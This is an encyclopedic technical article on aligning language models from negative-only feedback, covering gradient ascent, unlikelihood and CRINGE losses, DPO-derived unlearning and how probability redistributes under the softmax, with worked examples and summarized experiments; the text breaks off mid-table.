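# Alignment from negative-only feedback and unlikelihood objectives

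## What it means to train on bad examples alone

Negative-only feedback is training data that identifies undesirable outputs of a language model but never supplies or identifies desirable ones. A typical item pairs a prompt with a harmful, false or repetitive response and labels the response as bad. Researchers have used such data since about 2019, first to stop models repeating themselves, later to remove harmful answers and memorized text, and since 2025 to train models on mathematics by penalizing only their wrong solutions.

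Alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as people intend, usually train on data that show which responses are good or better than others. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Negative-only data show only which responses to avoid. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, making a bad response less likely makes others more likely, and the labels do not determine which.

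### Reasons to do without good examples

The most common reason to train on bad examples alone is that they cost less to collect than good ones. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, proposed the method as a substitute for RLHF for teams with little money. Users report bad answers for free, and red teams (testers who try to provoke failures) can produce them in bulk, partly by machine, while a good answer often needs a paid writer. Yao and colleagues assert this cost difference but do not measure it. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) and *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) repeat the claim in much the same words. The claim is plausible for crude harms but less obviously true of subtle errors, where spotting the mistake can take as much expertise as writing the correct answer.

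Yao and colleagues also argue that a team able to make only one improvement should stop harmful answers, because one harmful answer among hundreds of good ones can lose a user's trust. They accept that, with this approach, "we have no information about what a desirable output would look like", and that the best possible result is a model that no longer gives the bad answer. They count nonsense in reply to a harmful prompt as acceptable. Their headline result, better alignment than RLHF with 2% of its computing time, should be read with that standard in mind, since RLHF aims for helpful answers as well as harmless ones.

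On some tasks, bad examples may be the only ones available. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) discusses hard problems in code, mathematics and safety assurance on which every attempt by the model may fail. A method that learns only from successes would learn nothing from these attempts. Even when good examples exist, they may not be very good. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports toxic responses among the preferred answers in human preference data.

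### Three settings under one name

The claim to use only negative examples means different things in different papers, and the differences affect how much of each result can be attributed to those examples.

In the strict setting, training uses only the bad responses and the starting model. Reinforcement learning that penalizes only wrong answers comes close to this. The model samples its own solutions, a program checks each final answer against a known correct one, and only the failures are used in the update. The checker needs the correct answers, but no update raises the likelihood of a response because it was right.

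Alongside the harmful pairs, Yao and colleagues assume a set of "normal" prompts from another domain, with responses written by a person or a machine. In their experiments on harmful answers, the bad examples came from a safety dataset and the normal ones from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Neither set shows the model a good reply to a harmful prompt, but the normal set keeps training it to produce coherent text while the harmful set trains it away from bad answers. Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or behavior from a trained model, call the harmful examples the forget set and the normal ones the retain set. The labels in this setting are negative-only, but the data also include ordinary text for the model to imitate.

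In the method of Duan and colleagues, the model generates several responses to each prompt, and training favors these over the response that a human marked as bad. No human has approved the generated responses, so the human feedback is still purely negative. But the loss still compares preferred responses with a rejected one, and the preferred responses are only as good as the model that generated them. The method therefore probably works best on a model that earlier training has already made helpful.

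Retained data and self-generated answers both serve as anchors, which provide a training signal for what the model should keep. An experiment with an anchor can show that negative labels suffice as human feedback, but not that lowering the likelihood of bad text suffices as training.

### Tokens, logits and likelihood

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

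pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The division makes the probabilities sum to one. If one token loses 0.2, the other tokens together gain exactly 0.2.

The likelihood of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. Maximum likelihood training, used in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the network to raise the log-likelihood of the text in the dataset. Gradient ascent (GA), the simplest way to learn from bad examples, instead lowers the log-likelihood of unwanted text, with no bound on how far. It is called ascent because it increases the usual training loss. Because the log-likelihood sums over tokens, GA pushes down the probability of every token in a bad response, including the harmless words.

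To limit the damage, many methods compare the model with a reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from before the training began. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q over responses y is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · [log p(y) − log q(y)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) measures how much more likely responses are under p than under q, on a log scale, averaged over responses drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

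RLHF penalizes KL(current‖reference), an average over the current model's responses, while the negative-only objective of Abdolmaleki and colleagues penalizes KL(reference‖current), an average over the reference model's responses. Because the reference model is fixed, training can shrink the second quantity only by raising the likelihood of the reference model's own responses. The penalty therefore works much like training on self-generated answers, even though it looks like pure regularization. This makes the strict setting closer to the one Duan and colleagues use than their names suggest.

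### Direct preference optimization

Several methods for negative-only data use part of a loss that needs good and bad responses in pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this loss to get the effect of RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Their derivation begins with the goal of RLHF: maximize the reward r, minus β times KL(current‖reference), where β sets the price of straying. For any reward this problem has an exact solution, in which the best model π* reweights the reference model π_ref:

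π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). So a language model, read against its reference, already defines a reward. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which a person prefers response y₊ to response y₋ with probability σ(r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs in the dataset:

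L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)] )

A training step on this loss raises the log-likelihood of y₊ and lowers that of y₋. It multiplies both changes by a weight that is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and small once it ranks them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. So how strongly training lowers the likelihood of bad answers needs to be controlled even when each one is paired with a good answer.

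The loss also depends only on the difference between two terms, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the bad one's likelihood drops faster. It compares the model with the reference only on the two responses in the pair, not on anything else the model might write.

Deleting the good response leaves

log( 1 + [π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)]^β )

Duan and colleagues considered the DPO loss with negative examples only and rejected it because, they argued, it merely minimizes the probability of the bad response and invites collapse, a rapid loss of general ability. Others built on it. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* describes negative preference optimization, an unlearning method from 2024, as this same loss. There is some reason to prefer it to plain gradient ascent on the bad response's loss. Its gradient is the gradient of log π(y₋|x) times a weight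 between 0 and β, and the weight shrinks towards zero as the bad response becomes unlikely relative to the reference model. Gradient ascent pushes in the same direction but without the shrinking weight.

### Where the probability goes

That direction follows from the softmax. The log-probability of token k is log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and its derivative with respect to logit i is 1 − pₖ if i = k and −pᵢ otherwise. The gradient is therefore the token's one-hot vector minus the vector of current probabilities. Lowering the log-probability moves the logits the opposite way, so the unwanted token's logit drops by 1 − pₖ and every other token's logit rises by that token's own probability.

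In a simplified example, a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with one of four tokens: Sydney (probability 0.50), Melbourne (0.30), Canberra (0.15) or Perth (0.05). The only label says that Sydney is wrong. One step of size 1 changes the four logits by −0.50, +0.30, +0.15 and +0.05. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 0.303, 0.405, 0.174 and 0.053, which add up to 0.935. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.32, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.06.

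| Next token | Start | One step against Sydney | Five steps against Sydney | Sydney removed, rest rescaled | One step against Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Melbourne | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Canberra | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The probability of Sydney falls by about 0.18, and about three quarters of that goes to the runner-up, Melbourne, which is also wrong. If Canberra, the correct answer, had been the runner-up, the same step would have looked like a success. The label doesn't distinguish the two cases because it only marks Sydney as wrong.

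Further steps make this worse. After five, with the gradient recomputed each time, Melbourne's probability is 0.93, and Canberra's has fallen well below its starting point although no label ever marked it as bad. In the column where Sydney is removed, the other three keep their original proportions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive this distribution, the reference model without the bad outputs, as the proper target of learning from negatives. Lowering only Sydney's logit would lead to it. But the gradient also raises each remaining logit in proportion to its probability, so the most likely alternative pulls further ahead of the others at every step.

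The last column shows the effect of penalizing Perth, which was already improbable and could lose only about 0.04. Sydney's probability still rises by 0.08, and the difference comes from Melbourne and Canberra. One label against a rare mistake has therefore made the most common mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and prove part of it for a simplified model in which only the final layer learns. A downward push always lowers the unwanted token's probability and raises that of the likeliest other token. If all tokens start equally likely, the others share the freed probability equally. The more the starting distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, as it commonly is in a pretrained model, the more probability the likeliest of the other tokens gains at the expense of the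 rest. A real network is messier than the four-token example because all prompts and positions share the same parameters, so an update on one response also affects similar text. The example's step size of 1 is also far larger than usual. But the same arithmetic applies to any model with a softmax output, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists unlearning, DPO and its variants, and common reinforcement learning algorithms among the methods that involve such downward pushes.

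Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, blame the effect for a loss of variety in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They found that the share of problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts did not keep rising during training. This evidence is indirect because their training also rewarded correct answers, which concentrates probability even without penalties.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same redistribution much more favorably. It says that training on wrong answers alone moves probability to other plausible candidates, guided by the probabilities the model already assigns them, which agrees with the table. This helps when the model's next most likely answer tends to be right, which is more plausible for a capable model working on mathematics than for an unaligned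 model answering a harmful prompt.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that enough prohibitions will leave only acceptable responses. Cheng reasons that people's preferences depend on context and are hard to describe completely, while errors are discrete, finite and separately checkable, and that each prohibition rules out some responses without readmitting others. Cheng exempts helpfulness, creativity and tone, which may have to be learned from positive examples.

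The argument works for a list of rules but not for gradient updates. A rule against answering "Sydney" doesn't affect whether "Canberra" is allowed, but five training steps against "Sydney" cut the probability of "Canberra" by more than half. Factual errors are also practically unlimited, since a model trained against "Sydney" could still answer "Melbourne", "Perth" or any other wrong town. Nor do all of Cheng's supporting cases rely on bad examples alone. The method of Duan and colleagues relies on self-generated answers, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) usually takes responses that people have marked as desirable along with undesirable ones.

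Later methods mostly keep the update direction from the example, the probabilities minus the one-hot vector. Some change its weight so that the update shrinks once the unwanted text is unlikely enough. Others add a KL penalty, retained data or the model's earlier answers to move probability back towards text worth keeping.

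## Unlikelihood training against repetitive text

Repetition was one of the first faults researchers tried to remove with negative examples. Greedy decoding, in which a model writes its most probable token at every step, often ends in a loop. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) show a model continuing a sentence about a multilingual song by repeating the word "Portuguese" over and over. They measured such loops by the share of n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) that were repeats, which was 43% in greedy continuations from their own model and 0.5% in human text. The paper appeared at a conference in 2020 as *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*.

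The repetition appeared even when the model only had to predict the next word of real text. Its top prediction was among the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word. Its predictions also used about 40% fewer distinct words than the real text.

The cause of the repetition was unknown, and Welleck and colleagues list three explanations from earlier work: the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, may favor repeats; repetition may be a property of human language rather than a fault of the model; or training on a fixed collection of text may not account for what people want generated text for. They accept all three as possible factors but attribute most of the problem to maximum likelihood training. Likelihood depends on the probability of the true next token, whether or not that token ranks first, but greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked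 token. In likelihood training, the model is also trained only on human text, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes, which accumulate as it generates text.

### The token-level and sequence-level losses

At each position in the training text, the token-level loss adds a penalty to the usual likelihood term:

L = −log p(xₜ) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over the negative candidates c

Here xₜ is the true next token and α sets the weight of the penalty. The negative candidates are all the tokens that have appeared earlier in the passage, except the true next token. When the model predicts the last word of "the cat sat on the mat", the candidates are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". When it predicts the second "the", that word is exempt because it is correct there. A program can extract the candidates from the text, so nobody has to label them. The candidates include many common words,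 so the penalty also discourages the model from overusing those words.

This loss trains only on human text, while the sequence-level loss trains on the model's own output. The model takes 50 tokens of human text as a prompt and generates the next 100 by greedy decoding. A program then marks each token that belongs to an n-gram that has appeared earlier. Each marked token adds −log(1 − p) to the loss, and unmarked tokens add nothing. These updates contain only negative examples, because no text shows what the model should have written instead of the repeat.

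However, Welleck and colleagues never used the sequence-level loss on its own. Each fine-tuning update used it with probability one half and otherwise used a loss on real text that included the likelihood term.

### How the penalty moves probability

If an unwanted token c has probability p, the derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to log p is p/(1 − p). The gradient of the unlikelihood loss is therefore the gradient of log p multiplied by that factor:

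∂L/∂zᵢ = [p/(1 − p)] · (1[i = c] − pᵢ)

where 1[i = c] is 1 for the unwanted token and 0 for all others. Unlikelihood training pushes in the same direction as GA, with a strength multiplied by p/(1 − p).

That factor matters most for rare tokens. A GA step of size 1 lowers the unwanted token's logit by 1 − p, which grows as the token becomes rarer, while an unlikelihood step of the same size lowers it by p. At p = 0.05, GA lowers the logit by 0.95 and unlikelihood by 0.05. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, one GA step against Perth raised the probability of Sydney, the most common mistake, by eight percentage points, whereas one unlikelihood step raises it by about half a point.

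Penalizing Sydney itself, which starts at 0.50, gives a less reassuring result. The factor is 1 at that point, so the first unlikelihood step is identical to the first GA step. Later steps shrink:

| Next token | Start | Two GA steps | Five GA steps | Five unlikelihood steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Melbourne | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Canberra | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
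| Perth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Five unlikelihood steps give roughly the same probabilities as two GA steps. The unlikelihood gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks as Sydney becomes unlikely, so both losses move this small model along nearly the same path, but unlikelihood slows down. This slowdown prevents the collapse in Canberra's probability that GA causes by the fifth step, although Melbourne, which is also wrong, still gains the most.

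The likelihood term changes this picture because it supplies the right answer. With one negative candidate of probability p, a step of size 1 on the full token-level loss changes the logits as follows:

- true next token: 1 − p*·(1 − α·p/(1 − p)), where p* is its probability
- negative candidate: −p·(1 + α)
- any other token: −pᵢ·(1 − α·p/(1 − p))

The true token's logit always rises and the candidate's always falls. Every other logit falls, as in ordinary training, while the candidate's probability p is below 1/(1 + α), and rises when p is above that threshold. With α = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so when the model gives a bad repeat a probability above 50%, the loss raises the logits of all other tokens, whether or not they fit. Below the threshold, some of these tokens can still become more probable even as their logits fall, because the softmax redistributes the probability the candidate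 loses.

### What the experiments found

In the 2019 preprint, Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. They trained it with either the ordinary likelihood loss or the token-level loss for up to 150,000 updates. Fine-tuning with the sequence-level loss took only 1,500 more updates. They tested the models by having them continue 50 words of unseen text with 100 new words, and the main measure was the share of repeated four-word sequences. Beam search, the alternative to greedy decoding, keeps several partial continuations (ten here) and looks for the most probable one overall. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better.

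| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level loss | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Likelihood, then sequence-level fine-tuning | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level loss, then sequence-level fine-tuning | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The short fine-tuning reduced repetition more than using the token-level loss throughout training did, and it didn't raise perplexity. The paper's headline figure, a 97% reduction, compares beam search after both kinds of training to greedy decoding from the original model. When both models use greedy decoding, the reduction is 87%.

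The sequence-level loss penalizes almost exactly what the repetition measure counts, so a large improvement on that measure is unsurprising. Human judgments are a better test of whether the text improved. Welleck and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of continuations and asked which was more natural. The model trained with the token-level and sequence-level losses beat the likelihood-only model in 82% of comparisons (41 to 9) when both used beam search. The model with only the token-level loss won 57% (17 to 13), which is not statistically significant.

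A harder test compared the unlikelihood model with two methods that reduce repetition during decoding and need no retraining. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most probable ones, and beam blocking prevents the model from reusing an n-gram. Crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model in 59% and 60% of comparisons, respectively, but neither result was statistically significant. Language researchers had a clearer preference for it, 30 to 6 and 25 to 9, but the sample was small. The screening of crowdworkers may also have favored the unlikelihood model. Their answers counted only if they picked human text over repetitive output from the likelihood-only model in two test questions, so people who didn't mind repetition were less likely to pass.

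The results partly support the paper's claim that the likelihood objective causes repetition. Models with the same architecture, the same training text and similar perplexity differed greatly in how much they repeated themselves. So a Transformer can avoid heavy repetition, but predicting text well isn't enough to prevent it. The results don't establish that the objective is the cause, though, because a penalty on repeats would probably reduce them whether they came from the objective, the architecture or the text. Every model in the experiment also kept the likelihood term that supposedly caused the problem.

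Welleck and colleagues also tested whether the penalty needs to target repeats by penalizing randomly chosen tokens in the model's continuations. On validation text, the likelihood-only model repeated 42.9% of four-word sequences under greedy decoding. Penalizing a random 10% of tokens reduced this to 25.3%, while targeting actual repeats reduced it to 13.0%. Penalizing a random 90% left it at 43.4% and halved the number of distinct words in the output, although it did reduce repetition under beam search. The 10% penalty may have helped because a random token from a looping model is often part of a loop. The 90% penalty applies to nearly everything the model writes, so it provides little information about what is wrong with the text.

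The method also reduced repetition in an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-2 medium. The model repeated 50.6% of four-word sequences before fine-tuning and 4.2% after 10,000 updates that mixed the sequence-level loss with ordinary likelihood training. Welleck and colleagues say that this preserved the quality of the language model, and perplexity fell from 20.75 to 18.49. Fine-tuning on the same text with likelihood alone lowered perplexity further, to 15.82, but still left 46.0% repeats. So the model predicted text somewhat less accurately with the penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning.

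None of these models trained on negative examples alone. The token-level loss supplies the correct next token in the same context where it penalizes wrong ones, which gives more guidance than the unrelated "normal" text that Yao and colleagues later used. The sequence-level updates are closer to that later method because they offer no correct alternative to a repeat, but the other half of the updates anchored the model with real text. No run left out the real text, so the experiments can't show whether the shrinking gradient alone would have kept the model fluent.

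### Implicit unlikelihood training

The unlikelihood loss can be applied only once the tokens to penalize have been identified. A program can easily find repeated n-grams, and *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2020) extended the loss to other faults in dialogue. But some faults are hard to trace to particular tokens. For example, a classifier may rate a whole passage as toxic without identifying the words responsible. For such cases, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, propose reinforcement learning with a score for the whole text, though they tested it only on repetition.

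In their method, the model writes a greedy continuation for each of several prefixes. Each continuation earns a reward R equal to 1 minus its share of repeated four-token sequences. The method then subtracts the average reward of the batch, R̄, and uses the difference to weight the log-likelihood of the continuation:

L = −(R − R̄) · (1/T) Σ log p(xₜ), averaged over the continuations in the batch

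where T is the length of the continuation. If a continuation is more repetitive than average, its weight is negative and the update lowers its log-likelihood, just as GA would. If it is less repetitive than average, the update raises its log-likelihood. Despite the method's name, its reinforcement learning step is therefore not purely negative: the model's less repetitive outputs serve as positive examples, although no person has approved them. The weight doesn't fade as a continuation becomes unlikely, but greedy decoding soon stops producing that continuation, so the training stops penalizing it.

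The full method alternates these updates with likelihood training and the sequence-level unlikelihood loss. Lagutin and colleagues compared it with ordinary unlikelihood training on two sizes of GPT-2. With greedy decoding and likelihood training in half of the updates, repetition fell from 5.6% to between 0.5% and 0.9% in the smaller model, depending on the settings, and from 2.4% to between 1.1% and 1.3% in the larger one. Perplexity hardly changed. The advantage mostly disappeared when the models sampled from a wide range of tokens, because both methods then repeated less than 1% of the time. The measure of repetition in these comparisons was also the reward used in training.

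Several variations worked less well. Training on randomly sampled continuations instead of greedy ones reduced repetition less. Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, made perplexity unstable. Rewarding each token separately worked worse than giving one reward to the whole continuation.

### The criticism that irrelevant tokens gain

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that the unlikelihood loss also makes irrelevant tokens more likely, because it lowers the probability of incorrect repeats without contrasting them with the correct next token. They count as irrelevant every token that is neither the correct one nor an incorrect repeat.

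With several negative candidates, it can even push up one of the candidates. Jiang and colleagues show that the penalty's gradient for a candidate with probability p is

p · (1 − Σ p′/(1 − p′)), summed over the other candidates, whose probabilities are p′

When the sum exceeds 1, the gradient is negative, so training raises the candidate's logit. If one repeat has probability 0.6 and another 0.1, the sum for the less likely repeat is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the penalty raises its logit.

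The derivation is correct, but it covers only the penalty. The token-level loss also has a likelihood term, which pushes down every token except the correct one. With α = 1, the less likely of two repeats gains only if the other's probability exceeds two thirds, and irrelevant tokens gain only if the sum of p/(1 − p) over all candidates exceeds 1. Three candidates at 0.3 each are enough to exceed that sum, so irrelevant tokens can gain without any dominant repeat. They are especially likely to gain in the loops the loss is meant to break. The objection applies fully to the sequence-level updates, which have no likelihood term.

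Welleck and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that the probabilities of other tokens can rise, and they presented this as a property of the loss, not a defect. That view is partly defensible because the upward push on each token is proportional to its current probability, so the thousands of very unlikely tokens get almost none of it.

When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with both unlikelihood losses, a learning rate of 0.00001 produced ungrammatical strings with runs such as "blind blind blind", so they had to reduce the rate by a factor of ten. Even then, the model's predictions became very uncertain towards the end of its continuations, with the chosen token only slightly more probable than other tokens. They attribute this to the sequence-level loss penalizing repeats without offering an alternative. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but the pattern is expected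 if the loss spreads probability over many tokens.

Their own loss contrasts each repeat with the correct next token:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(z_c − z_true)), summed over the negative candidates c

Raising the correct logit or lowering the repeated one reduces this loss, which doesn't depend on the other logits. Training with this loss and the usual likelihood term reduced repeated four-token sequences under greedy decoding to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for the two unlikelihood losses and 50.9% for likelihood alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to unlikelihood training because the lower learning rate left more repetition than the higher one would have. The contrastive loss also gave worse perplexity on 50-token passages, at 64.0 compared with 27.4 for unlikelihood training. After excluding highly repetitive examples, Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in overall quality between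 the two methods, with human raters choosing the contrastive model 48% of the time and the unlikelihood model 43%.

Lin, Han and Joty (2021) raise a different, mistaken objection in *Straight to the Gradient*. They argue that when a repeat's probability exceeds 1/(1 + α), training may lower the correct token's probability, because that would make the gradient smaller. But gradient descent minimizes the loss, not the size of the gradient. In the formula above, the correct token's logit still rises in this case, and by more than usual.

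In Lin and colleagues' experiments on Wikitext-103, the token-level loss with α = 1 reduced repeated three-word sequences from 42.4% to 29.1%, but perplexity rose from 13.2 to 16.1, a larger increase than Welleck and colleagues had found. Lin and colleagues propose an alternative, ScaleGrad, which scales down the probabilities of words not yet used in the passage before computing the likelihood loss, so the model has to raise them further when they are correct. ScaleGrad reduced repetition to 14.3%, with a perplexity of 14.2.

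Both alternatives use the correct next token from real text. With a single repeat, the contrastive loss is −log σ(z_true − z_c). This has the same form as the DPO loss, but it compares two tokens instead of two responses and uses no reference model. Minimizing it raises the correct token's logit instead of irrelevant ones, but negative-only data do not provide a correct token.

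## Negative examples for consistent and safe dialogue

Comparing strings is enough to find repeated phrases, but not insults or contradictions. When researchers turned to insults and contradictions in dialogue models in 2019, they needed other sources of negative examples.

### Negative training against malicious and dull replies

In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) worked on two faults: malicious replies such as "no one will help you", and the constant use of stock replies such as "I don't know". Their models were small recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer, trained on technical support chats (Ubuntu), telephone calls (Switchboard) or film subtitles (OpenSubtitles).

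For the first fault, they wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences and searched for inputs that would trigger them. The search changes an input one word at a time and keeps the changes that make the malicious sentence more likely. A sentence counts as a hit if the search finds an input that makes the model give the sentence's words at least the probability it typically gives the words of real replies. Training then lowers the sentence's log-likelihood by plain GA, stopping when it is no longer a hit to limit how far GA can go, and the search starts again. Each negative update comes with a likelihood update on the original dialogues, which the model needed to keep its performance in preliminary experiments.

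He and Glass also ran the search on 500 malicious sentences that they had left out of training:

| Dialogue data | Hits, training list | Hits, unseen list | Hits, unseen list, with paraphrases in training | Perplexity, with paraphrases in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2.0% | 0% | 59.5 → 62.1 |
| Switchboard | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 2.6% | 42.8 → 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 6.0% | 70.8 → 74.1 |

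The unseen sentences were close to the training sentences, such as "you are so stupid" and "you are stupid", so the results show only that the training carries over to rewordings, not to malice in general. Adding 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the training list covered more of those rewordings.

He and Glass soon found that GA sometimes made harmless words improbable in ordinary dialogue when those words were frequent in the malicious list. They therefore exempted seven tokens, including "you", "I" and "are", from the penalty.

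To reduce stock replies, He and Glass took negative examples from the model's own output. During training, they counted the model's recent replies and penalized any reply whose share exceeded a threshold, while a likelihood update raised the probability of the human reply to the same input. On Switchboard, the share of the most common reply fell from 37.4% to 9.8%, about the same as in human dialogue. But the penalty also applied to the token that ends every reply, so the model began to write long, ungrammatical replies. He and Glass therefore cut the penalty on that token to a tenth, since removing that penalty altogether made replies extremely short.

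Human raters preferred the retrained Switchboard model in 36% of comparisons and the original in 18%, with ties in the rest. He and Glass report a significant margin on all three datasets, but the OpenSubtitles result was only 22.6% to 19.0% in 300 comparisons, which could easily be chance. They also noticed that the more varied replies sometimes had nothing to do with the input. In *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that penalizing frequent replies misses generic replies that are rare and encourages rare replies that are meaningless. They instead train a second model to produce a generic reply to each input, then train the dialogue model to differ from it.

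### Unlikelihood for copying, overused words and contradictions

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* replaced gradient ascent with the unlikelihood loss, whose effect on the model weakens as the unwanted token becomes less probable. The experiments started from a Transformer trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples and combined each penalty with likelihood training on human-written text.

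For copying and repetition, a program again found the negative examples, which were tokens in the model's replies that belonged to a phrase already used in the conversation or in the same reply. On ConvAI2, a dataset of small talk between people playing assigned characters, copied phrases fell from 11.3% to 3.5% and repeated ones from 2.1% to 0.2%. On ELI5, a dataset of long answers to questions, penalizing only repetition reduced it from 61.7% to 5.5%. Word overlap with the human answers (the F1 score) rose from 0.13 to 0.18, and human raters preferred the new answers.

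Against overused words, the loss penalizes tokens in the model's own replies, with a weight that depends on how much more often the model uses a word than people do:

β = p_model · log(p_model / p_human)

The most common words, which account for 40% of human usage, made up 49.1% of the original model's output. The strongest penalty reduced this to 39.9%, but 5.7 of the 9.2 percentage points went to moderately common words, which rose to 33.9%, above their 30% share of human usage. The rarest words gained only half a point, reaching 7.3%, still well below their human share of 10%. This fits the softmax arithmetic, which raises likelier alternatives more. The penalty also worsened perplexity, from 11.4 to 14.4.

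Identifying contradictions required human judgment, which came from an existing dataset, Dialogue NLI. Its labels, derived from crowdworkers' annotations, mark whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictory pairs served as negative examples and the rest as positive ones. For example, if a speaker has said that they don't like running, "I love running" is a negative example and "I despise running" is a positive one.

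Before this training, the model had a lower perplexity on contradictions (12.5) than on neutral sentences (36.7), probably because a contradiction repeats many words from the sentence it contradicts. Afterwards, perplexity rose to 248.9 on contradictions and 39.4 on neutral sentences. Given one of each, the model assigned the neutral sentence the higher likelihood 78% of the time, up from 18%.

The original model had not been trained on the positive pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. But the neutral sentences became no easier to predict, which suggests that most of the improvement came from penalizing contradictions. As a side effect, the perplexity of one class of consistent sentences rose from 17.5 to 26.6. With a full conversation as context, the perplexity of contradictions rose much less, from 35.9 to 63.5. All these figures measure how the model scores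 sentences that someone else wrote, so they don't show how often it contradicts itself when it writes its own.

### How the CRINGE loss finds an alternative

The contrastive loss of Jiang and colleagues needs the correct token, which a reply marked as bad doesn't supply. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, take a substitute from the model's own predictions. The name stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation". For each token of a bad reply, the method works as follows:

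1. Compute the logits for the next token, given the prompt and the preceding part of the bad reply.
2. Take the k tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the bad token. The experiments used k = 5.
3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to its probability.
4. Apply a loss that falls as the drawn token's logit rises above the bad token's.

The loss is

L = log(1 + exp(z_bad − z_drawn))

A training step of size 1 lowers the bad token's logit by g and raises the drawn token's logit by the same amount, where

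g = p_bad / (p_bad + p_drawn)

The CRINGE term changes only the logits of the bad token and the sampled token. Its gradient shrinks once the bad token is much less likely than the sampled one, so this loss is also bounded. Good replies get ordinary likelihood training, and a weight α sets the strength of the CRINGE term relative to the likelihood loss.

To see how this differs from unlikelihood, suppose a chatbot answers an insult with "You are" and a label marks the next token, "stupid", as bad. The model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.40, "awful" 0.30 and "right" 0.20, and a thousand other tokens share the remaining 0.10 equally. With k = 2, CRINGE draws "awful" 60% of the time and "right" 40% of the time. One step of size 1 gives these rounded results:

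| Next token | Start | Unlikelihood | CRINGE, "awful" drawn | CRINGE, "right" drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid (marked bad) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
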